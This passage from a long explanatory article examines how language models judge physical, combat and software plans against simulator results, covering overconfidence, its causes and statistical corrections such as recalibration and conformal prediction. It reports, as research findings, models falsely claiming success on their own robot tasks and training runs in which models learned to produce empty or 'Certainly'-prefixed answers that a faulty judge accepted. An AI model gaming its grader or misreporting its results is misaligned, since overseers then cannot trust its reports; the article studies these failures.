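The semi-rigid method's consistency comes at a possible cost. The rulebook number is the player's own estimate in another form, so if a player claims 90% for a hopeless action, the rules set the difficulty at 3 and the action succeeds on 18 of 20 rolls before any bonus or penalty. Any overconfidence in the plan passes into the result. A free umpire treats the player's odds as just one more claim and can reject them, but its own estimate varies more. (Closeness to the rulebook doesn't fully explain consistency, though. Gemini kept the rulebook's difficulty in 93% of its semi-rigid rulings and Opus in only 16%, yet Opus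 was the more consistent of the two.)

A game of this kind also can't show whether its umpire is overconfident, because the umpire's probabilities determine how often actions succeed. If a free umpire gives an action a 90% chance, the die makes such actions succeed about 90% of the time. Running the game a thousand times would bring the two figures closer together without adding any information about the real world. The combat simulator that ranked the seven attack plans at least had rules for range, movement and damage that didn't come from the language model's opinion of each plan.

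### A translator in front of a simulator

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a research centre that works for the US government, has built tools of both kinds. In its Strategic AI Gaming Engine (SAGE), chatbots can play policymakers, foreign leaders and the umpire. According to Breaking Defense's *Johns Hopkins is building classified versions of its AI wargaming tools*, APL's James Miller admitted that games played entirely by AI tend to go "off the rails". APL values these games mainly for finding possibilities that people should examine further.

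APL's other tool, GenWar, uses a simulator called AFSIM (the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling) to compute the result. The US military uses AFSIM to model weapons and battles. It can run many scenarios quickly, but a team of specialists often needs a month or more to enter the forces, tactics and terrain for one. With GenWar, a user describes the scenario in ordinary English, and a language model turns the description into AFSIM inputs within minutes.

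This arrangement prevents some of the errors described in earlier sections. AFSIM doesn't score the prose, so a plan gets no credit for being well written. The language model doesn't have to track each aircraft's position, and its opinion of the plan doesn't directly affect the result. AFSIM also rejects nonsensical inputs. Andrew Mara of APL gives the example of a chatbot that claims to have landed 16 aircraft on the moon.

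A language model can mistranslate a commander's plan into one that is still physically possible. Suppose a commander says, "Keep the fighters back until the jammer is in position." A correct translation makes the fighters wait for the jammer to arrive, but a wrong one might send them off ten minutes after the jammer leaves. The two versions give the same result if the jammer is on time, but if it is late, the second sends the fighters in unprotected. A simulator could run the wrong version without an error and report losses for a plan the commander never proposed. The model could also fix a flaw in the commander's plan while translating it, and the simulator would then approve the improved version instead of the original.

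Language models often made translation errors of this sort in symbolic planning, but those error rates don't apply to GenWar, which uses different models and a different input format. Johns Hopkins APL's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* says the team set up a new scenario in less than two weeks, but gives no rate of correct translations. APL could estimate this rate by having specialists check a sample of inputs against the users' requests. It could also translate each request several times and see whether the simulated results differ, much as Epstein did with the umpires.

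Even a faithful translation of a spoken plan has to fill gaps, because the plan seldom gives every speed, height and firing rule. If the language model chooses the missing values, it can influence the result without judging the plan. The opponent's behaviour matters at least as much, as the air-attack study found when the same plans were tested against different defences. APL built a scenario with two friendly players and one enemy, and a language model could play any of them. A weak enemy player would make a poor plan look good, even if the simulator's physics were perfect.

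The language model may also be used again after the run, to interpret the output. In a typical war game, an analyst writes down how the forces should behave, codes this into AFSIM and examines the output to find what performed best. APL tested a language model on all three tasks. A model that reads the output can overlook heavy losses in a run that reached its goal, or draw a firm conclusion from very few runs. Keeping the simulator's figures next to the model's summary would make such mistakes easier to catch.

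Even with accurate combat models, a simulator leaves out some of what decides a battle. In November 2026 Eliahu Niewood, who directs studies and analysis for the Department of the Air Force, said that the Air Force does not really know how to include the fog of war, the confusion and missing information of real combat, in its war games. Losey (2026), in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, reports Niewood's suggestion that AI might help by playing the commanders and operators. If language models take those parts, their judgement will again affect the result, this time through the simulated officers' decisions. Testing a plan would then require many runs that vary the simulated commanders as well as the chance events.

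## What causes the gap, and where the cases differ

The experiments in the earlier sections measured different things, and only some measured overconfidence. In this table of the main cases, "before" means that the model gave its judgement before the plan ran.

| Study | What the model judged | When | Form of the judgement | What served as truth | What the results show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
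| Huang and colleagues | Seven attack plans | Before | Ranks, from marks out of 5 | Score in a combat simulator | Misranking |
| Valmeekam and colleagues | Its own block-stacking plans | Before | Valid or invalid | Exact validator | Invalid plans accepted |
| Stechly and colleagues | Block-stacking plans and puzzle answers | Before | Valid or invalid | Exact checkers | Too much acceptance or too much rejection, depending on the problem |
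| Lu and colleagues | Nothing (it wrote and revised kitchen plans) | – | None | Simulated kitchen | Plan failure only |
| Oota and colleagues | Household plans by other models | Before | Marks from 0 to 3 | Task completion in a text simulation | Marks unrelated to success |
| Shaji and colleagues | Its own household task | After | Success or failure | Object positions in the simulator | Overconfidence |
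| Marques and colleagues | A car's planned path | Before | Verdict with a probability | Collisions in a driving simulator | Missed collisions, and some overconfidence in one of two models |
| Gao and colleagues | Records of simulated drives | Mostly after | Collision or no collision | Collisions in a driving simulator | Missed collisions |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Software repairs | Before, during and after | Probability | Hidden tests | Overconfidence |
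| Barkan and colleagues | Its own programming tasks | Before and during | Probability | Tests | Overconfidence |
| Henley, on DASH-3 | Nothing reported | – | None | Unnamed evaluators' opinions | Invalid options only |

Four of these studies show overconfidence. Two of them are about software, and in the household study the robot had already finished. The car-path study is the only one in which models gave probabilities for physical plans in advance, and there one small model was somewhat overconfident and another was not. There is therefore little direct evidence that language models are overconfident about physical plans they have only read, but much more evidence that they misjudge such plans in one direction or another.

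Some of the apparent misjudgements may also be errors in the simulation results used for comparison. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) tested the programs that decide whether a simulated robot has succeeded, and found that they counted some failures as successes and vice versa. Repairing the programs changed the published success rates.

### Reasoning errors and missing information

A judge can be wrong because it reasons badly about what the text contains, or because the text leaves out something that matters. Splitting the Brier score separates the two. For each plan, let p be the judge's stated probability, b the best estimate anyone could make from the same text, f the success rate given all the facts, and o the outcome, 1 or 0. Averaged over many plans,

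(p − o)² = (p − b)² + (b − f)² + f(1 − f)

The terms on the right measure faulty reasoning, missing facts and chance, in that order. The cross terms drop out because b is the average of f over all the situations that fit the text, and f is the average of o over repeated runs.

The robot arm that had to pick up a block always succeeded with a sound grip, but succeeded in only one run out of five at the highest slip setting. Suppose that half of all arms have a sound grip and half slip at that setting, and that a judge who sees only the steps of the plan always gives a 95% chance of success. The best estimate from the steps alone is 60%. Faulty reasoning then contributes (0.95 − 0.6)² ≈ 0.12 to the Brier score, missing facts contribute 0.16 and chance contributes 0.08. Better reasoning alone could remove only the 0.12, but a judge who was also told which grip the arm has could remove the 0.16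 as well.

A judge that gave 60% every time would fail to tell the good arms from the bad ones, but it wouldn't be overconfident. So missing facts produce overconfidence only when the judge also assumes that everything the text doesn't mention is in order. That assumption counts as a reasoning error only if the judge could have estimated how often grips slip.

### Facts absent from the text

One test is to add the missing fact and ask the judge again. If its estimate for the slippery arm drops from 95% to about 20%, it lacked only the fact. If the estimate stays at 95%, the judge also has a reasoning problem. Nobody has run this test on the gripper, because Joy's experiment had no judge.

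The household robot case is a small example of a missing fact. Shaji and colleagues told the robot to put all the objects away on the shelf, and many models tried to pick up the television. Nothing in the text they had read indicated that it couldn't be moved. After an error message supplied that fact, they went on to shelve the mug, the box and the cube. A judge reading the plan in advance would not have had that message.

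Missing facts can't fully explain the gap, though, because some of the largest measured gaps come from software, where the reviewer can read nearly everything that decides the outcome. Some software cases are exceptions, such as the dark-mode repair, which depended on the exact name of a setting in other software.

### Weak numerical and spatial reasoning

To isolate this cause, an experimenter has to keep the facts the same and change how much calculation they require. An early version of the driving study, *Risk-Aware Driving Scenario Analysis with Large Language Models* (Gao, Piccinini and Betz, 2025), did almost exactly that. It described the same 100 collisions in three ways and asked three models which vehicle or other obstacle the car had hit.

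| Description | What the model still had to work out | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Map coordinates, speeds and headings | Distances, directions and closing speeds | Under 25% |
| Positions and movements relative to the car | Whether the paths met | About 75% |
| Distance and time to collision, with danger thresholds | Which values were dangerous | Over 90% |

A program computed the later descriptions from the same records as the first, so the answer was available every time. The failures with map coordinates were reasoning errors. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the last description also came with thresholds. The researchers also gave credit when a model named the right obstacle but called it a near miss.)

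Poor arithmetic looks like optimism when the judge's task is to find a fault, because a judge that can't find one says the plan is safe. It doesn't in itself favour optimism. In the later version of the study, which included safe drives, Gemini missed nearly all the collisions described in map coordinates and raised no false alarms. Someone reading its verdicts could have mistaken its poor geometry for optimism about the driving.

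All three models date from 2024. Newer ones can follow coordinates much better, at least on a grid.

### Losing track of the state

*LLM-BabyBench* (Malek, Choukrani and colleagues, 2025) tests separately whether models can predict a plan's result and whether they can write a plan that works. The world is a grid of rooms with doors, keys, balls and boxes. The prompt gives the position of every object and the effect of every action, so the model doesn't have to see, guess or remember anything. In the prediction task, the model reads a list of actions such as "left" and "forward" and states where the agent ends up and which way it faces. In the planning task, the model writes the list itself, and a program carries it out. The success rates below are for long sequences, with one attempt.

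| Model | Predicting the result of 26 or more actions | Writing a plan that needs 21–30 actions | Writing a plan that needs more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 93% | 59.6% | 36.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77% | 48.1% | 22.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 45.4% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 8.2% | 6.1% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 18% | 0.0% | 2.0% |

Malek and colleagues conclude that the strongest models can simulate this world well enough to check a plan somebody gives them. If so, losing track of the state isn't the main reason their own plans fail.

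The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. When no wall or closed door is in the way, the model can work out the final position from the turns and steps alone, without using the map. The prediction and planning tasks also used different levels, and the model had to report only one position and one direction, whereas a judge of cooking plans has to remember what has touched every board and knife. Still, Kimi-K2.5 scored 96% and Opus 90% on levels with a locked door, where the map does matter.

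The written answers of the two Claude models suggest why a model that can follow 26 actions would submit a plan that runs into a wall. The models worked out how far away the target was, proposed a route of two straight stretches, and looked through the list of objects for anything in the way. If something was, they moved the route over by a row or a column and looked again, settling on the first route that seemed clear. The procedure that Malek and colleagues describe doesn't include going through the finished list of actions one at a time.

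A model may fail to track the state because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use it. Asking it to write out the state after each action distinguishes the two, since this helps only a model that has the ability. When Bohnet and colleagues gave such instructions for block-stacking, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share of valid plans rose from 68% to 89.5%, but the smaller Gemma-2 27B didn't improve.

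The grid world also shows how a plan can look complete and still fail. In a third task, the models split a mission into subgoals. One mission was to pick up a green key after opening a red door and going to a blue one. GPT-5.4 listed opening the red door but left out the other doors on the way. The list covers everything named in the mission, so a judge who compares the two texts would probably pass it. The judge has to trace the route on the map to find the fault. On missions with ten or more subgoals, no model wrote a list that worked as written. When a program was allowed to add missing steps, between 53% and 72% of the lists reached the goal.

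### Neglect of compounding risk

If each of a route's ten legs has a 97% chance of success, a judge that neglects compounding estimates the chance for the whole route at close to 97%, when it is actually about 74%. A researcher could test for this error by asking the judge for the chance of each step and of the whole plan, and varying the number of steps. None of the studies in the table reports such a comparison.

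In the grid-world planning tests, Opus 4.6 succeeded 99.7% of the time when the plan needed at most ten actions and 22.2% when it needed more than 30. A judge that gave every plan a 90% chance would be about 10 points too low on the short plans and 68 points too high on the long ones. So if judges neglect how the risk of failure compounds over steps, the gap should grow with plan length. But models also lose track of the state more often in long plans, which would widen the gap in the same way. Giving the judge a correct probability for every step would separate the two causes, because any remaining error would come from multiplying the probabilities.

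The estimates that Kaddour and colleagues collected during software repairs don't fit this explanation well. When a run is going well, its chance of success should rise as fewer steps remain. A judge that ignored the remaining steps would presumably keep its estimate steady, but Claude's estimates fell by 46 points in the runs that went on to succeed.

### Neglect of opponents who react

In the combat case, Huang and colleagues blame plan 2's failure in the simulator on a defence that predicted where the aircraft would go. This doesn't show that the language model failed to account for the defence's reactions when it ranked the plan fourth.

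If the model did overlook them, its ranking should agree better with results against a defence that makes no predictions than with results against one that does. The study's numbers allow a rough check, provided its two sets of seven plans are the same. The rank correlation between the model's order and the plans' success rates is −0.43 against the defence without predictions and −0.39 against the defence with the specially trained prediction model. These are nearly equal, so there is no sign of the expected pattern, although a sample of seven plans could easily miss quite a large effect.

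A better experiment would have the model judge each plan twice, once with a description of how the defence reacts and once without. If the description brought the model's ranking closer to the simulator's, the model had lacked information. If it made no difference, the model either couldn't work out the consequences or could have but didn't.

There is some evidence that a lack of information was part of the problem. The defence's prediction model, trained on records of simulated battles, predicted where units would move with an average error of only 0.18 map units. Six general-purpose models of about the same size, without that training, were off by between 0.95 and 18.01, and the much larger Qwen3-32B was off by 6.05. Model size clearly doesn't explain the difference, but the training may not explain all of it, because the comparison doesn't include the defence's own model before training.

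### Accepting fluent work

A language model may give a well-written plan a better mark than it deserves. The cleanest test is to rewrite a plan in better and worse prose, without changing its steps, and see whether the mark changes. If only the other proposed causes were at work, the mark would not change, because the facts and the amount of reasoning stay the same.

Experiments of this kind exist for judges of answers, mostly in mathematics, but not for judges of physical plans. Gupta and Joshi collect several in their survey. In one, a model had been trained with rewards from another model that scored the individual steps of an argument. When researchers rephrased the trained model's answers, 43% of the gain in score disappeared, so a good part of the improvement was in wording. In another experiment, judges received stock openings to a piece of reasoning, or single symbols such as a colon,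 instead of answers. The average rate at which they accepted these varied enormously between models, from 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B to 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for o1, a reasoning model.

The survey also describes a judge that worked without a reference answer. As the model writing the answers got stronger, the share of wrong answers that the judge caught fell from 68% to 17%. Stronger models presumably write more convincingly, but they also make subtler mistakes, and this experiment doesn't show which caused the drop.

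For software repairs, fluency can't be the main cause of overconfidence, because most of it was there before the repair was written. Once the models could read the finished patch, GPT's average estimate rose by only three points, Claude's fell by three, and Gemini's fell by 22. The patch may still have made it harder to tell good repairs from bad ones, as the dark-mode example suggests, but that is a problem of discrimination rather than overconfidence.

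Overconfidence seems to depend on what the model looks for when it reviews a repair. Under ordinary review, the models gave 72% of the failed repairs at least a 70% chance of success. When Kaddour and colleagues told them to look for bugs, that share fell to 45%. Some of the drop came from lower estimates overall, since the estimates for good repairs fell as well.

### Training that rewards confident answers

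Developers now train models partly with a program that checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The same answer gets the same reward whether the model adds "I'm 95% sure" or "I'm 40% sure". This training therefore doesn't encourage accurate statements of confidence, though it doesn't reward overconfidence either.

Suppose instead that the reward also subtracts (p − o)², where p is the model's stated confidence. If answers like this one are correct with frequency f, the average deduction is

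(p − f)² + f(1 − f)

which is smallest when p equals f. The model now does best by stating its true chance of being right. Kaddour and colleagues mention work by Damani and colleagues that has added calibration rewards to this kind of training.

Training can also make a model sound more certain at the expense of accuracy if an assured tone earns more reward. Gupta and Joshi describe an artificial case in which a faulty checker of arithmetic answers also accepted wrong answers that opened with "Certainly". The trained model's accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. It is unknown whether anything similar happened to the commercial models in the table.

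To test whether the reward affects confidence, researchers would have to train copies of one model with different rewards and ask them all for probabilities on the same plans. Any difference could then come only from the reward. The studies in the table used finished models whose training differed in many ways. The small driving models that Oh and Lee trained on accident videos come closest to this test. When its training data included written reasoning, one of these models reported accidents much more often but was no better at recognising them. Training can evidently shift a model's threshold for reporting an accident without improving its judgement, and in this case it lowered the threshold.

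### The best-scoring plan is usually overrated

Overrating can also arise when the judge is unbiased. Suppose a judge scores 20 plans and we choose the one with the highest score. Each score is the plan's true quality plus an error, and the errors average zero. True quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 10 points.

The scores then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1 points. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score should be about 1.87 × 14.1 ≈ 26 points above the average. To see how much of this is real, we need the expected quality of a plan with a given score:

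expected quality above average = (score above average) × σ_Q² / (σ_Q² + σ_E²)

Here σ_Q is the standard deviation of quality and σ_E is that of the judge's error. They are equal, so only half of the winner's 26-point lead over the average, about 13 points, reflects quality. The other half is error that happened to favour the winner, which is part of why it came top.

| Plans compared | Winner's score above average | Winner's true quality above average |
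|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 16.4 | 8.2 |
| 20 | 26.4 | 13.2 |
| 100 | 35.5 | 17.7 |

Choosing the winning plan is still sensible, because a plan picked at random would be no better than average. A perfect judge would have found one about 19 points above average. But it is a mistake to believe the winning score. If the standard deviation of the error were 20 points instead of 10, the highest-scoring of 20 plans would score about 42 points above average but actually be only about 8 points better than average.

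Using more judges helps only to the extent that their errors differ. According to Gupta and Joshi, nine leading models used as judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. If the same were true here, averaging all nine would cut the winner's overrating from about 13 points to about 8, while nine independent judges would cut it to about 2.

The selection effect is easy to distinguish from a judge's generosity because it appears only in plans chosen for their high scores, while a generous judge overrates the whole set on average. The coding agents rated one repair for each task, and no one picked out the repairs with the best ratings, so selection can't explain their overconfidence. It probably explains much of the 84% false-positive rate in block-stacking, where GPT-4's search ended with the first plan it accepted.

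A planner that revises its work to improve a judge's rating also searches through many candidates, even if it outputs only the last. In the extreme case, the search finds the kind of answer the judge is worst at assessing. Gupta and Joshi also describe ten training runs against a language-model judge, five of which ended with the model producing mostly empty answers that the judge accepted.

### Where the cases disagree

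No single cause fits all the results, since some of them show judges that were too harsh and others show judges that did well.

The selection effect also makes plans at the bottom of a ranking look worse than they are. The worst-scoring of 20 plans should score about 26 points below average when its true quality is only about 13 points below. Plan 5 in the combat study may be an example, since the language model ranked it sixth and the simulator ranked it fourth. The model was right about plan 7, however, which it ranked last. Other cases of underrating need a different explanation. Claude Opus 5 marked its own programs more than ten points too low on average, and nobody had selected those programs for their low marks.

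GPT-4's rejections in graph colouring were certainly reasoning errors. It accepted 6% of the colourings when 24% were correct, so it was underconfident by the simplest measure. The prompt listed every connection in the network, so no facts were missing, but Stechly and colleagues found that GPT-4 typically picked two unconnected points of the same colour and claimed they were connected. In the Game of 24, it sometimes correctly calculated that an expression came to 24 and still marked it wrong.

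Most of the models that judged well had complete rules and a procedure for applying them. The block-stacking models that checked each action in writing had both, and so did the agents that could run their mathematics through a proof checker. GPT-6 Astra's reports on its robot programs are harder to explain this way. It had to judge from camera images, as Claude Opus 5 did, but it made far fewer false claims of success. The sample is small, but it suggests that some of the difference comes from the model rather than the task.

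No reader could have foreseen some of the failures from the plan alone. Across the three slip settings, the robot arm ran the same plan 15 times, dropping the block in nine runs and delivering it in six. A judge who knew only that overall rate and gave each run a 40% chance of success would have been perfectly calibrated, but still 60 points too low on every success and 40 points too high on every failure.

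## Using simulation results to correct a model's judgement

A team with a simulator can give some plans to both the language model and the simulator, then use the comparison to correct the model's judgement of the rest. These corrections range in effort from simple arithmetic on old results to retraining the model or simulating each plan several times.

### Converting scores into success rates

Recalibration leaves the judge as it is and converts its scores. The team collects past plans that have both a stated probability and simulated results, fits a curve linking the two, and reads each new plan's corrected probability off the curve. In Platt scaling, a common choice, the curve has two adjustable numbers, a and b:

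corrected probability = σ( a × logit(p) + b )

Here p is the judge's probability, logit(p) is ln( p / (1 − p) ), and σ turns a logit back into a probability. The team picks the a and b that make the recorded successes and failures most likely. For the 500 simulated flights of the pharmacy's five routes, a is about 1.36 and b is about −2.04. The last column below uses isotonic regression, which replaces the smooth curve with a step function that never decreases.

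| Route | Judge's probability | Success rate in simulation | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 80% | 88% | 82.5% |
| B | 90% | 85% | 72% | 82.5% |
| C | 85% | 60% | 58% | 60% |
| D | 80% | 40% | 46% | 40% |
| E | 75% | 35% | 37% | 35% |

Both methods lower the average estimate from 85% to the actual 60%, and the Brier score falls from 0.28 to 0.20. These results overstate the improvement, because the same flights were used for fitting and scoring. Neither method improves the ranking, though. Platt scaling still puts A ahead of B, because its coefficient *a* is positive and a higher score therefore always gives a higher corrected probability. For the same reason, the AUROC and the rank correlation don't change. Its estimate for B is worse than the original, 13 points too low instead of 5 too high. Isotonic regression can't reverse the order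 either, but it can give neighbouring scores the same probability, so A and B end up tied.

*What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (2026) reports a typical case. Across 23,391 answers to mathematics problems, stated confidence averaged 79%, but only 52% of the answers were right. The AUROC was 0.72, so confidence was of some use in telling right answers from wrong ones. After isotonic recalibration, only 14% of the answers had a score of 70% or more, and 91% of those were correct. Fitting a recalibration doesn't take many examples. In *Pinocchio* (2026), about 100 labelled examples cut the calibration error from 0.271 to 0.050, and *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found a substantial improvement with 50. These studies mostly used questions with known answers, whereas each example for a physical plan may require many rollouts.

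Some scores cannot be corrected this way. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) describes a score for which accuracy was about 75% at a confidence of 0.2, 63% at 0.5 and 90% at 0.8, and then declined, so no curve that only rises can calibrate it. If scores are unrelated to success, the fitted curve is nearly flat. The scores in Oota and colleagues' household study were close to unrelated, so after recalibration nearly all of DeepSeek's fixed plans would get an estimated chance of success of about 55%. These estimates would be calibrated but would not help in choosing a plan.

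The curve can also become inaccurate when conditions change. If the pharmacy fits it to summer flights, the corrected probabilities will probably be too high in winter storms. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the relationship between predicted confidence and actual success changes when the overall success rate changes. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) used Platt scaling to lower the Brier scores of four models by 0.077 to 0.102, but declined to call it a usable method because it needs results from the same field as the new cases.

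The correction can change the ranking only if it uses information besides the score, such as the number of legs or the forecast wind. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) uses the probabilities of the words the model generated at every step, but these are available only for agents that have already acted, not for plans that nobody has run.

### Correcting an average with a hundred simulations

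Sometimes the question concerns a whole batch, for instance what share of a planning tool's output would work. Suppose a judge reads 1,000 plans and passes 80% of them. The team draws 100 of the plans at random and simulates each one often enough to decide whether it meets the required standard. The judge had passed 82 of these, but only 60 meet the standard. The judge's pass rate was therefore 22 points too high in the sample, and subtracting the same 22 points from the whole batch gives

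80% + (60% − 82%) = 58%

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this idea into a general method that gives valid confidence intervals however poor the judge is. Let Ŷ be the judge's verdict on a plan and Y the simulator's result, each 1 or 0. With N plans judged and n of them simulated,

estimate = (1/N) Σ Ŷ + (1/n) Σ (Y − Ŷ)

where the first sum covers all the plans and the second only the simulated ones.

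By chance, plans that the judge rated favourably made up 82% of the sample, compared with 80% of the batch. If these plans tend to do better, the 60% from the sample is a little too high for the whole batch.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance for a version in which the first average covers only the 900 plans without a simulation. This version puts the estimate at 57.8%, and the 95% margin is about

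1.96 × √( Var(Ŷ)/900 + Var(Y − Ŷ)/100 )

The second term dominates, and it depends on how often the judge and the simulator disagree about the same plan. The judge passed 82 plans and 60 worked, but these totals don't determine the number of disagreements. If the judge passed every plan that worked, the judge and the simulator disagree on 22 plans. If the judge instead rejected three plans that worked, they disagree on 28. If they disagree on 44, the judge's verdicts are practically unrelated to the results.

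| Disagreements in 100 plans | Margin with the formula above | Margin with the tuned version | Margin from the 100 simulations alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | ±8.5 points | ±8.1 points | ±9.6 points |
| 28 | ±9.8 points | ±8.8 points | ±9.6 points |
| 44 | ±12.5 points | ±9.6 points | ±9.6 points |

A bad judge can make the basic method worse than ignoring the judge. The tuned version prevents this by giving the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative. For yes-or-no verdicts, it amounts to finding the share of plans that met the standard under each verdict, then weighting those shares by how often the judge gives each verdict. In the middle row, 57 of the 82 plans the judge passed (69.5%) and 3 of the 18 it rejected (16.7%) met the standard. Weighting these shares by the judge's overall pass and rejection rates, 80% and 20%, gives an estimate of 59%. The gain is modest,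 about the same as simulating another 18 plans.

An older correction, borrowed from disease testing, estimates the share of good plans using the rates at which the judge passes good plans and bad ones. Chen and colleagues prove that this estimate has a larger variance than the newer correction's. For the middle row of the table, it gives 53%, with a margin of error of about 23 percentage points.

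The correction depends on choosing the 100 plans at random. Suppose the team simulates the shortest routes instead because they run fastest, and the judge happens to be right about short routes. The correction is then close to zero, and the estimate for the whole batch stays near 80%. No formula can detect this mistake from those 100 plans. In *Demystifying Prediction-Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) warn about a second mistake, which they call double-dipping. If the team has already used the 100 plans to improve the judge's prompt, the judge will do unusually well on them, and the correction will be too small.

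Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, apply the same formula with a simulator in place of the judge and real-robot trials as the ground truth. They needed 20–25% fewer real trials to get similar bounds on the robot's performance.

A corrected average says nothing about which plans belong to the 58%.

### Discarding weak plans before simulation

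In screening, the judge assesses plans individually and discards those that look weak, and the simulator tests the rest. Passing a bad plan wastes some simulation time, but the team finds the fault, whereas wrongly discarding a good plan goes unnoticed because the plan is never simulated. The rate of false rejections therefore limits how many good plans the team can find. If the judge discards 15% of the good plans, the team can find at most 85% of them, however many simulations it runs.

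Using GPT-4's old verdicts to screen 500 block-stacking plans would have left 195 for the validator and discarded 305, including 24 of the 155 valid plans. In Mystery Blocksworld, the same screen would have discarded nearly all the valid plans, even though about 80% of GPT-4's verdicts there were correct. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a judge makes a good screen. An overconfident judge is safer for screening than a harsh one because it discards fewer valid plans, though it leaves more plans for the validator to check.

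To measure false rejections, the team has to simulate some of the discarded plans. Suppose the judge discards 200 of the 1,000 plans, the team simulates 50 of these at random, and 8 meet the standard. The best estimate is that the judge wrongly discarded 32 good plans, with a 95% range of roughly 14 to 58. A random sample of 100 from all 1,000 plans would include only about 20 discards, so it is better to sample the discards separately. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that choosing how many accepted and rejected cases to check can also narrow the interval for the overall average.

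With a calibrated judge, the team can let some good-looking plans skip the simulator too. Say a simulation costs 1 unit, using a plan that fails costs 20, and discarding one that would have worked costs 5. For a plan with probability p of working, the expected costs are

- 20 × (1 − p) for accepting it without a simulation,
- 5 × p for discarding it,
- 1 for simulating it.

Discarding a plan is cheapest when p is below 20%, accepting it is cheapest above 95%, and simulating it is cheapest in between. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, prove that with a calibrated judge there is always a best policy of this form, with two thresholds. The judge saves money only when it scores plans below 20% or above 95%, so even a perfectly calibrated judge saves nothing if it gives every plan 60%, because the team still has to simulate them all. If the judge is overconfident,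 a plan scored at 96% may really have an 80% chance of success, so accepting it costs 4 units on average instead of 0.8.

Kiyani and colleagues also designed a procedure that doesn't rely on calibration. It adjusts both thresholds as results come in and occasionally, at random, sends a case that looks clearly good or bad for a reliable check anyway. Without these random checks, the system could keep accepting bad cases without getting evidence of its mistakes. They tested the procedure on small Sudoku puzzles, with a decision at each proposed digit.

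| Method | Puzzles solved | Reliable checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable check at every step | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Two thresholds, 1% target for each kind of error | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Two thresholds, 10% target | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Cheap score only | 33.6% | 0 |

The strict version solved almost as many puzzles as checking everything, with 46% fewer checks. The reduction was smaller on the hardest mathematics problems, where the low-compute scores were less decisive. The error targets hold only on average over all cases. A screen could keep its false rejections at 5% overall while rejecting most of the good plans for long routes, so an audit should assess each kind of plan separately.

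### A threshold with a guarantee

Conformal prediction also sets a threshold from past cases, but it comes with a guarantee about how often the right answer survives. Suppose a language model chooses among five routes and gives each a share of its confidence. The pharmacy has 19 past deliveries for which it knows the right route. For each of them it calculates

s = 1 − (the share the model gave to the right route)

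A high s means the model gave the right route little support. For a 90% guarantee, the pharmacy takes the 18th smallest of the 19 values as its threshold. For a new delivery, it keeps every route whose s is no higher than that threshold.

If the new delivery resembles the old ones, the s of its right route is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 positions among the 19 old values. It therefore has an 18 in 20, or 90%, chance of being at or below the 18th smallest value. With n past cases and an allowed error rate α, the position to use is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

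If the threshold is 0.85, the pharmacy keeps every route with a share of at least 15%. When the model gives the five routes 50%, 30%, 12%, 5% and 3%, the pharmacy keeps the first two. An overconfident model often gives the right route a tiny share, which raises the threshold, so the pharmacy keeps more routes. The guarantee still holds, but the model's choice becomes less informative. False alarms were a similar drawback of the driving monitor that Marques and colleagues calibrated.

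The argument holds only if new cases are interchangeable with the old ones. If the 19 deliveries took place in calm weather and the next one is in a storm, the 90% no longer applies. Even without a storm, 90% is an average over deliveries, and the rate could be 99% for short routes and 60% for long ones.

*SafePath* (Doula, Mühlhäuser and Sanchez Guinea, 2025) applies this to driving. One copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned on recorded drives, writes several candidate paths from a description of the scene. A second copy answers a multiple-choice question about which path is best, and its probabilities for the answer letters are the shares. The threshold comes from 5,000 recorded cases. If only one path remains, the car takes it. If several similar paths remain, a formula picks the one predicted to hit the fewest other road users. If the remaining paths differ too much, a human decides.

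In highway-env, a small driving simulation, SafePath had a success rate of 98%, compared with 73% for GPT-Driver, an earlier system built on a language model. The test had ten runs of 100 frames each. A rate of 98% can't be a share of ten runs, so it is presumably a share of the 1,000 decisions. The difference is large, but ten runs are few, and decisions within a run are far from independent.

The result also doesn't isolate the effect of the conformal step. In a separate test on recorded drives, the researchers removed parts of the system. The collision rate was 0.44% with path writing alone, 0.20% when the formula also picked the path, and 0.13% with the conformal step added. Most of the improvement therefore came from calculating collisions, as one might expect given how badly language models calculate them from coordinates.

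The guarantee is weaker than it looks. The conformal argument concerns a set of paths that contains the right one with the chosen probability. Doula and colleagues extend this to the single path the car drives, but a set with one safe path can contain unsafe ones too, and the car might pick one of those. They measure similarity by comparing the wording of the paths, and two lane changes in the same words can differ by the few metres that decide whether there is a crash. The argument also requires that the first model wrote at least one safe path. When the researchers measured how often the right path survived, they added the recorded human path to the candidates themselves, which they couldn't do on the road. (In the main tests the similarity rule was loose enough that a human never took over.)

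### Training the model on outcomes

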